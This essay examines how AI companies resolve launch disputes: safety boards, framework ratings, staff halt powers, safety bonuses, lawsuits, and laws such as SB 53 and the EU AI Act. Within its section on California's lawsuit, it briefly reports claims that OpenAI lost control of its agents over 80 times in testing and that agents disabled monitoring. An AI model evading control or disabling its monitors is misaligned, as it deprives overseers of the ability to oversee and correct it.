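OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to approve major releases in advance. In late 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in Bing in India without that approval, as Daniel Kokotajlo told The New York Times in 2024. Microsoft at first denied that the test had used GPT-4. It then confirmed that a small test had included answers from an early version and that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand, though the board approved it later.

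Keach Hagey reported in The Wall Street Journal in 2025 that OpenAI's independent directors learned of the test only when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway, on the way out of a six-hour board meeting at which nobody had mentioned it. Hagey also reported that Altman told the directors the joint board had approved three improvements to GPT-4. When Toner asked for the documents, she found approval for only one.

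In the India test, Microsoft bypassed the joint board rather than overruling it. Companies could prevent this by building the review into their release software, so that a model can't reach customers until the reviewers approve it. A penalty for skipping review would also help. Kokotajlo said that when the joint board learned of the test, it did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing the product more widely. An automatic pause on the next release would have given Microsoft's managers a reason to consult the board first.

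### How the written rules score

Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI rated 12 frameworks, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They used 65 weighted criteria, mostly adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Frameworks scored from 0% (no mention) to 100% (an exemplary rule) on each criterion, with firm promises scoring higher than phrases such as "may consider". Governance made up a quarter of the total. One researcher scored the governance criteria, and two others checked all the scores. The ratings first appeared in December 2025, and these figures come from a 2026 revision.

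| Company | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 34% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 33% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 18% |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 16% |
| Amazon | 21% | 18% |
| Naver | 18% | 10% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% |
| Meta | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 20% |
| Magic | 10% | 11% |
| Cohere | 7% | 8% |

Most of the companies have written down how they decide whether to release a model, and 10 of the 12 scored at least 50% for this. They are much worse at giving anyone the job of contradicting the decision-maker. Seven scored 10% or less for functions that challenge management, and the median score for a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%. Most companies could improve a lot by copying their peers, since a company that adopted the best governance rule from each of them would score 75%, compared with a median of 20%.

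The ratings measure whether a rule exists, not whether it works. OpenAI got 90% for having its Safety Advisory Group, even though leadership can decide without it, and 90% for its board committee. Companies may also ignore their written commitments. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card after promising in its framework to share test results. SaferAI had helped G42, an Abu Dhabi company, write the framework that came second on governance, so that score warrants some caution. The ratings also predate Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its promise to pause alone.

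### Auditors and staff who can stop a launch

Seven of the 12 companies, including OpenAI and Meta, scored 0% for internal audit. In banks and other large companies, internal auditors check how well people who take risks, and the specialists who are supposed to restrain them, do their jobs. They don't approve products, and they report to the board instead of to the managers they examine. Jonas Schuett, who studies AI governance, argued in 2023 that frontier developers need internal auditors, partly because directors otherwise depend on executives to tell them about the risks.

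An auditor with access to release records could have told OpenAI's directors about the test in India, and could count how often executives override halts. But an audit can be too narrow to catch a bad rule. Microsoft scored highest for internal audit, at 50%, because its framework is subject to the company's independent auditors, though it is unclear whether they examine the risks or only the paperwork. Anthropic's May 2025 policy limited its outside reviewers to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Such a reviewer could confirm that everyone had followed the halt procedure without checking whether the threshold was far too high.

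A company could also let safety staff trigger a short pause themselves, as oil workers can under stop-work authority. How well this works depends heavily on how many people have to agree. Suppose each member of a ten-person team has a 60% chance of signing a petition against a dangerous launch and a 20% chance of signing one against a harmless launch, independently of the others. If one signature is enough, the team will stop 89% of harmless launches. If the rule requires four, it will stop 12% of harmless launches and 95% of dangerous ones.

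If fear makes staff half as willing to sign, for example because a colleague has just lost her job, requiring four signatures would stop only 35% of dangerous launches. Real colleagues also share evidence and influence one another, so they may all miss the same danger. Anonymous signatures would reduce the fear, and ending the pause after a week unless a board committee extends it would limit the delay from a false alarm.

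### How the power can fail

A company can weaken a halt by changing the threshold that triggers it. xAI's draft framework set specific limits on what its models could do. According to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded these limits in cyberattack tests, and the final framework, published in August, omitted them.

OpenAI once said it would not release a model with more than "medium" risk. In April 2025 it changed its framework so that it could consider releasing even a "critical" one if a rival had already released something similar, Fortune (2025) reported. To do so, it must confirm what the rival has done, announce the change, keep its own safeguards stricter than the rival's, and judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. The old limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, so the two rules are more similar than they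 sound.

The timing of a change can matter as much as its content. In the same framework, OpenAI said it expected to update its rules before any of its models reached the "Critical" level. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, after concluding that Astra might already have reached that level. A company may well learn most about its rules when it applies them to a real model, but by then the people rewriting them know which product is waiting to launch. OpenAI's leadership also makes the final decision on changes to the framework, after advice from the Safety Advisory Group. A company could reduce the temptation to loosen its rules for a waiting product by applying any looser threshold only to models it has not yet begun to train.

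Outsiders can at least see some changes. OpenAI's separate framework for regulators requires it to show the board committee any material changes and publish its reasons within 30 days of the update.

Late information can make a halt useless even if the threshold for halting stays the same. OpenAI's board committee meets safety staff regularly, but company leaders brief it on the tests for major releases, so the people it oversees control much of what it learns. The safety staff may also be behind, and directors who rely on them would then hear of a problem even later. Before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI often ran several evaluations at once, and employees struggled to keep up with the data, according to a Reuters report in Business Standard, *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack*.

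Members who depend on the company's leaders may hesitate to use their power. OpenAI's leadership can drop a troublesome member of the advisory group by not renewing a one-year appointment. The board committee is more independent, but part-time directors can't examine a frontier model by themselves. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode and a frequent critic of OpenAI, told O'Brien that he was "cautiously optimistic" about the committee, particularly if it could hire its own staff.

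A power to halt launches can also weaken if it is never used. If a committee has never stopped a launch, its first halt will look like a vote of no confidence in the chief executive, and its members may save the power for a catastrophe. Short, routine halts would make the next one easier. Kolter's committee could publish how many releases it reviewed, delayed and approved with conditions each year, without naming any product. Calvin said the October 2025 commitments might be "a really big deal" or "just be the words on paper", and those three numbers would help outsiders judge which description is right.

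## Can pay, liability and law change who wins?

Pay, lawsuits and regulation can give executives and product managers their own reasons to delay a launch. The safety team still can't halt one, but ignoring its advice could cost someone a bonus or land the company in court.

### Microsoft ties bonuses to security

The best-documented attempt to use pay to change who wins such disputes involves computer security. In 2023 hackers linked to China broke into Microsoft's email service and took about 60,000 emails from the US State Department. A federal review board found that Microsoft could have prevented the attack and blamed a culture that put speed to market and new features ahead of security, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

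In *Prioritizing security above all else*, Microsoft's chief executive, Nadella, told employees in May 2024 to "Do security" whenever it conflicted with another priority, even at the expense of new features. He also promised to base part of senior leaders' pay on security. The next month, in *Microsoft’s work to strengthen cybersecurity protection*, the company's president, Brad Smith (2024), accepted responsibility for every failing the board had identified. Neowin's *Microsoft now says employees will be graded on their cybersecurity contributions* reports that he told Congress that, from July, security would determine one-third of the "individual performance element" of each senior leader's bonus, and every employee would discuss it in performance reviews. ITPro's *Microsoft was slammed for its lax cyber security practices* adds that a committee of Microsoft's board of directors would do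 the scoring, with advice from an outside party that Microsoft did not name.

One-third of that element was a small part of Satya Nadella's pay. Microsoft's 2025 proxy statement, which explains executives' pay to shareholders, shows that individual performance decided 30% of his cash bonus, so security decided 10%. His target bonus was $7.5 million, which made the security part worth $750,000. The board scored him at 140% of target, so he received $1.05 million for security. A score of zero would have reduced his total pay that year, about $96 million, by about 1%.

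His stock award had a target value of $50 million. It depended on revenue growth in areas such as cloud services and games, and then on how Microsoft's shares performed against those of other large companies. Moving from the middle of that ranking to the top fifth would raise the award by half, or about $25 million. An executive with such an award would still have a strong financial reason to choose faster growth over a security delay.

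The board mostly cited effort to justify the 140% score. Microsoft had put the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers on security, started a programme with European governments and helped more than 700 rural hospitals. In July 2025, just after the year the score covered, hackers used flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint software to break into hundreds of organisations, including the American agency that maintains nuclear weapons. At the 2024 hearing, Congressman Seth Magaziner had suggested that Microsoft should be able to take back security bonuses because flaws may surface years later, according to Government Technology's *Congress probes Microsoft on Exchange breach, cyber failures*. Microsoft's policy on reclaiming pay covers misconduct and restated accounts, so it probably doesn't cover honest mistakes.

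Nobody has shown that the bonuses made Microsoft's products more secure. The engineers are a large commitment, but it is hard to tell what prompted it, because the memo, the board's report and the pressure from Congress all came within a few months of one another. Less than three weeks after the memo, Microsoft announced Recall, an AI feature that takes frequent screenshots so that people can search what they have done on their computers. Outside researchers soon showed that malicious software could easily read what it stored. Security won that dispute before the new bonus rules began, when Microsoft pulled the feature from its June launch. The company released a more secure version widely in April 2025.

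Nadella asked for a smaller cash bonus in 2024 because of the security failures, GeekWire reported, but his total pay still rose 63% because Microsoft's shares had done well. His total pay fell by about 6% in 2026. *Microsoft says Stripe’s Collison brings ‘deep expertise in technology’* (Constantin, 2026) links that year's lower cash bonus to weak revenue from Xbox games.

### How people would game a safety bonus

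Transocean owned the Deepwater Horizon rig, where an explosion killed 11 people in 2010. A quarter of its executives' cash bonuses depended on safety, which the company measured partly by the rate of recorded injuries. Transocean told shareholders that 2010 had been its best year ever for safety, and paid safety bonuses. It could do this without falsifying anything because one explosion adds little to an injury rate that covers a whole fleet. After a public outcry, the executives gave the money to a fund for the victims' families.

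An AI company could easily end up with similar measures. If a product manager's bonus depends on the number of incidents, the manager gains each time somebody records one as a minor bug. If it depends on how many safety findings the team resolves before launch, adding a notice to the settings menu may count as resolving one. Such bonuses could also give product teams another reason to keep the safety team out of early meetings, because the people who report faults would be reducing their colleagues' pay.

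A company can make the bonus harder to game by holding back part of it for several years, and by penalising faults that outsiders discover much more heavily than those the team reports itself. Dropping the launch bonus is simpler and doesn't require anyone to measure safety.

### What lawsuits add to the cost of a launch

In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay a group of American states $17 billion over ten years, according to NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026). Claims Journal's *Meta Agrees to Pay Up to $16.7 Billion in Social Media Case* (2026) reports that the court filing gives a maximum of $16.7 billion. The states had accused Meta of designing Facebook and Instagram to be addictive to children and hiding what it knew about the risks. Meta denied the allegations, and the agreement needed a judge's approval.

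This is about $1.7 billion a year, less than 1% of Meta's 2025 revenue. According to Nairametrics' *Meta agrees to pay up to $16.7 billion* (2026), Meta's shares rose by as much as 4.1% that morning before falling back. Investors may therefore have feared something worse.

The settlement's other terms could do more for safety staff. National Law Review's *Meta Settles Multistate Child Safety and Privacy Litigation* explains that users under 18 will get a two-hour daily limit and an overnight block, which only a parent can remove. An independent auditor will have broad access to company information and will be able to contact the states' attorneys general directly. Meta also may not mislead people about its safety features, and the states can enforce this without proving a separate breach of consumer law. At the trial, the states confronted the head of Instagram with an internal document showing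 that only 1.8% of teenagers used "Take a Break", a feature he had promoted. Under the settlement, an employee who has such a figure can warn marketing that its claims may be illegal, and the auditor may see the figure too.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). He blames a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, so a court may examine how OpenAI settles conflicts between the two. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reported OpenAI's reply that the lawsuit singles it out over a challenge every major AI developer has identified. At least eight other states were already suing OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT's users.

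The size of any penalty will depend on how the court counts violations. California is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalty would be $200,000 per defendant, which would be too small to matter much to OpenAI. If it instead counted a misleading statement once for each of a million users, the penalty would be $2.5 billion per defendant. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and change its practices, which could cost it more than the penalties. No court has ruled on the claims.

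Lawsuits increase the share of the harm that a company bears. In the earlier example of a $4 million delay, the company would wait if its share were above 40%. But many victims never sue, and some of those who do lose their cases. If the company had to compensate the victims of only one leak in four, it would bear 25% of the harm on average and would still launch. Courts would have to award 1.6 times the actual harm in each successful case to raise its share to 40%.

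Liability deters companies least from causing the largest disasters, because a company can't pay more than it owns. It also works slowly. States sued Meta in 2023 over products whose managers may have left the company long before any settlement.

### When a warning becomes evidence

An internal warning is strong evidence that a company could have foreseen a harm. Even voluntary disclosures can be used against the company in court. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), California's complaint cites OpenAI's own report that its agents had disabled monitoring, and its later finding that more capable models are harder to supervise.

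An executive who receives a written objection therefore takes a greater legal risk by overriding it. But the company also has a reason to prevent written objections. In the same example, suppose a leak costs the company $100 million if it had no warning and $250 million if it ignored one. The delay cuts the chance of a leak from 3% to 1%.

- With a warning on file, the company would expect to lose 0.03 × $250 million = $7.5 million if it launched on time. If it heeds the warning, it spends $4 million on the delay and expects to lose another 0.01 × $100 million = $1 million from the remaining risk, or $5 million in all, so it waits.
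- With no warning, it launches on time and expects to lose 0.03 × $100 million = $3 million.

The company is $2 million better off if nobody tests for the problem. If courts treated a failure to test as severely as an ignored warning, not testing would also cost the company $7.5 million, and it would want the test.

Companies in other industries have discouraged written warnings. In 2008 General Motors gave employees a presentation advising them not to use words such as "defect" and "deathtrap" in reports. American regulators published the presentation in 2014, after the company had taken about a decade to recall cars with a deadly ignition fault. Anton Valukas, a lawyer who investigated the delay for the company, found that some employees didn't take notes at safety meetings because they believed the company's lawyers didn't want them to.

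Meta's critics accuse it of doing something similar with research on children. In September 2025 The Washington Post reported that four current and former employees had given Congress documents about this. The employees said Meta had changed its rules for sensitive research soon after Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked internal studies in 2021. Under the new rules, they said, staff could involve lawyers so that findings might stay confidential in court, or write about findings more vaguely and avoid terms such as "illegal". Meta called this a false narrative built from a few examples and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in its virtual reality division since 2022.

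The next month a judge in Washington, DC, found that Meta's lawyers had advised researchers to remove or limit findings about harm to teenagers to reduce the company's liability. Meta said the advice was routine and that nobody had deleted any findings. There is much less public evidence about whether the leading AI developers discourage written warnings.

### What the new laws require

A law can require a company to run tests and keep records, so that it can't reduce its liability by staying ignorant. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that train the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act, which lawmakers amended to resemble SB 53, takes effect in January 2027.

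The European Union's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. A voluntary code of practice explains how they can comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

| | EU AI Act and code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
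|---|---|---|---|
| Internal responsibility | Named roles for oversight, risk management and internal assurance, with adequate resources | The company must describe its internal governance | Similar to California |
| Safety framework | Goes to the EU's AI Office, with a public summary if needed | Public, and the company must follow it | Public, and the company must follow it |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
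| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

The duty to follow a published framework is probably the most useful part of SB 53 in a dispute over a launch. A safety reviewer can tell a vice-president that skipping a promised test would break the law as well as company policy. But the company writes the framework, and SB 53 doesn't limit how much risk the company may accept. OpenAI also has separate frameworks, one for regulators and one that is voluntary, so the state may find it harder to enforce a promise that appears only in the voluntary one.

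The European code deals more directly with the safety team's position. Companies that sign it promise to give the people who manage severe risks enough staff, money, information and computing power. Such a promise could have helped OpenAI's Superalignment team, which struggled to get computing power. Signatories also promise to let staff challenge decisions about severe risks, and to give the people who assess those risks enough independence to be unbiased.

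A company with $20 billion in revenue could be fined $600 million in Europe, whereas California's maximum fine for one violation is a quarter of the cost of the delay in the example. None of these laws gives a safety team a vote on a launch, but the European Commission can require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, a power that neither state law creates. Both state laws deal with catastrophic risks, so they would do little to help staff who object to a flattering chatbot.

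### Protection for people who speak up

Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, so they do little for employees who warn about dangers that break no law. Current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made this argument in their June 2024 letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to stop using contracts to prevent criticism about risks and to support a culture of open criticism. They also asked for an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation, and a promise not to punish employees who go public after other channels have failed.

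SB 53 gives safety staff some protection. A developer may not silence or punish them for reporting a catastrophic danger, or a breach of the law, to the authorities, their managers or colleagues who can investigate. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to whoever used it and share the reports with directors every quarter. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

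SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious risks. A product engineer who notices the same danger must rely on more general laws. SB 53 also doesn't protect conversations with journalists or outside evaluators, such as those that preceded OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers in October 2026. New York's act has no whistleblower section.

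European law comes closest to meeting the letter's last demand. Since August 2026 the EU's general whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act. They apply to contractors as well as employees, and they can protect someone who goes public after the authorities fail to act.

### The risk of box-ticking

Safety staff already use the law to win support, and a rule can help them before it takes effect. Deng and colleagues say that companies that expect regulation may build up their responsible AI work in advance, and they recommend that policymakers make use of this. They also want regulators to hold companies accountable more for substance than for following procedures.

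The sociologist Lauren Edelman found that American judges in discrimination cases increasingly accepted an employer's complaints procedure as evidence of fair treatment, without checking whether it worked. A regulator that only checks whether an AI company has published a framework could make the same mistake. The safety team might then spend more time on documents that protect the company in court and less on testing products.

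A regulator could instead ask for the last 20 objections that safety staff recorded, what the company did about each, and who decided. It would need to be suspicious of a company with none, because a company that expected trouble over every recorded objection would discourage staff from recording them.
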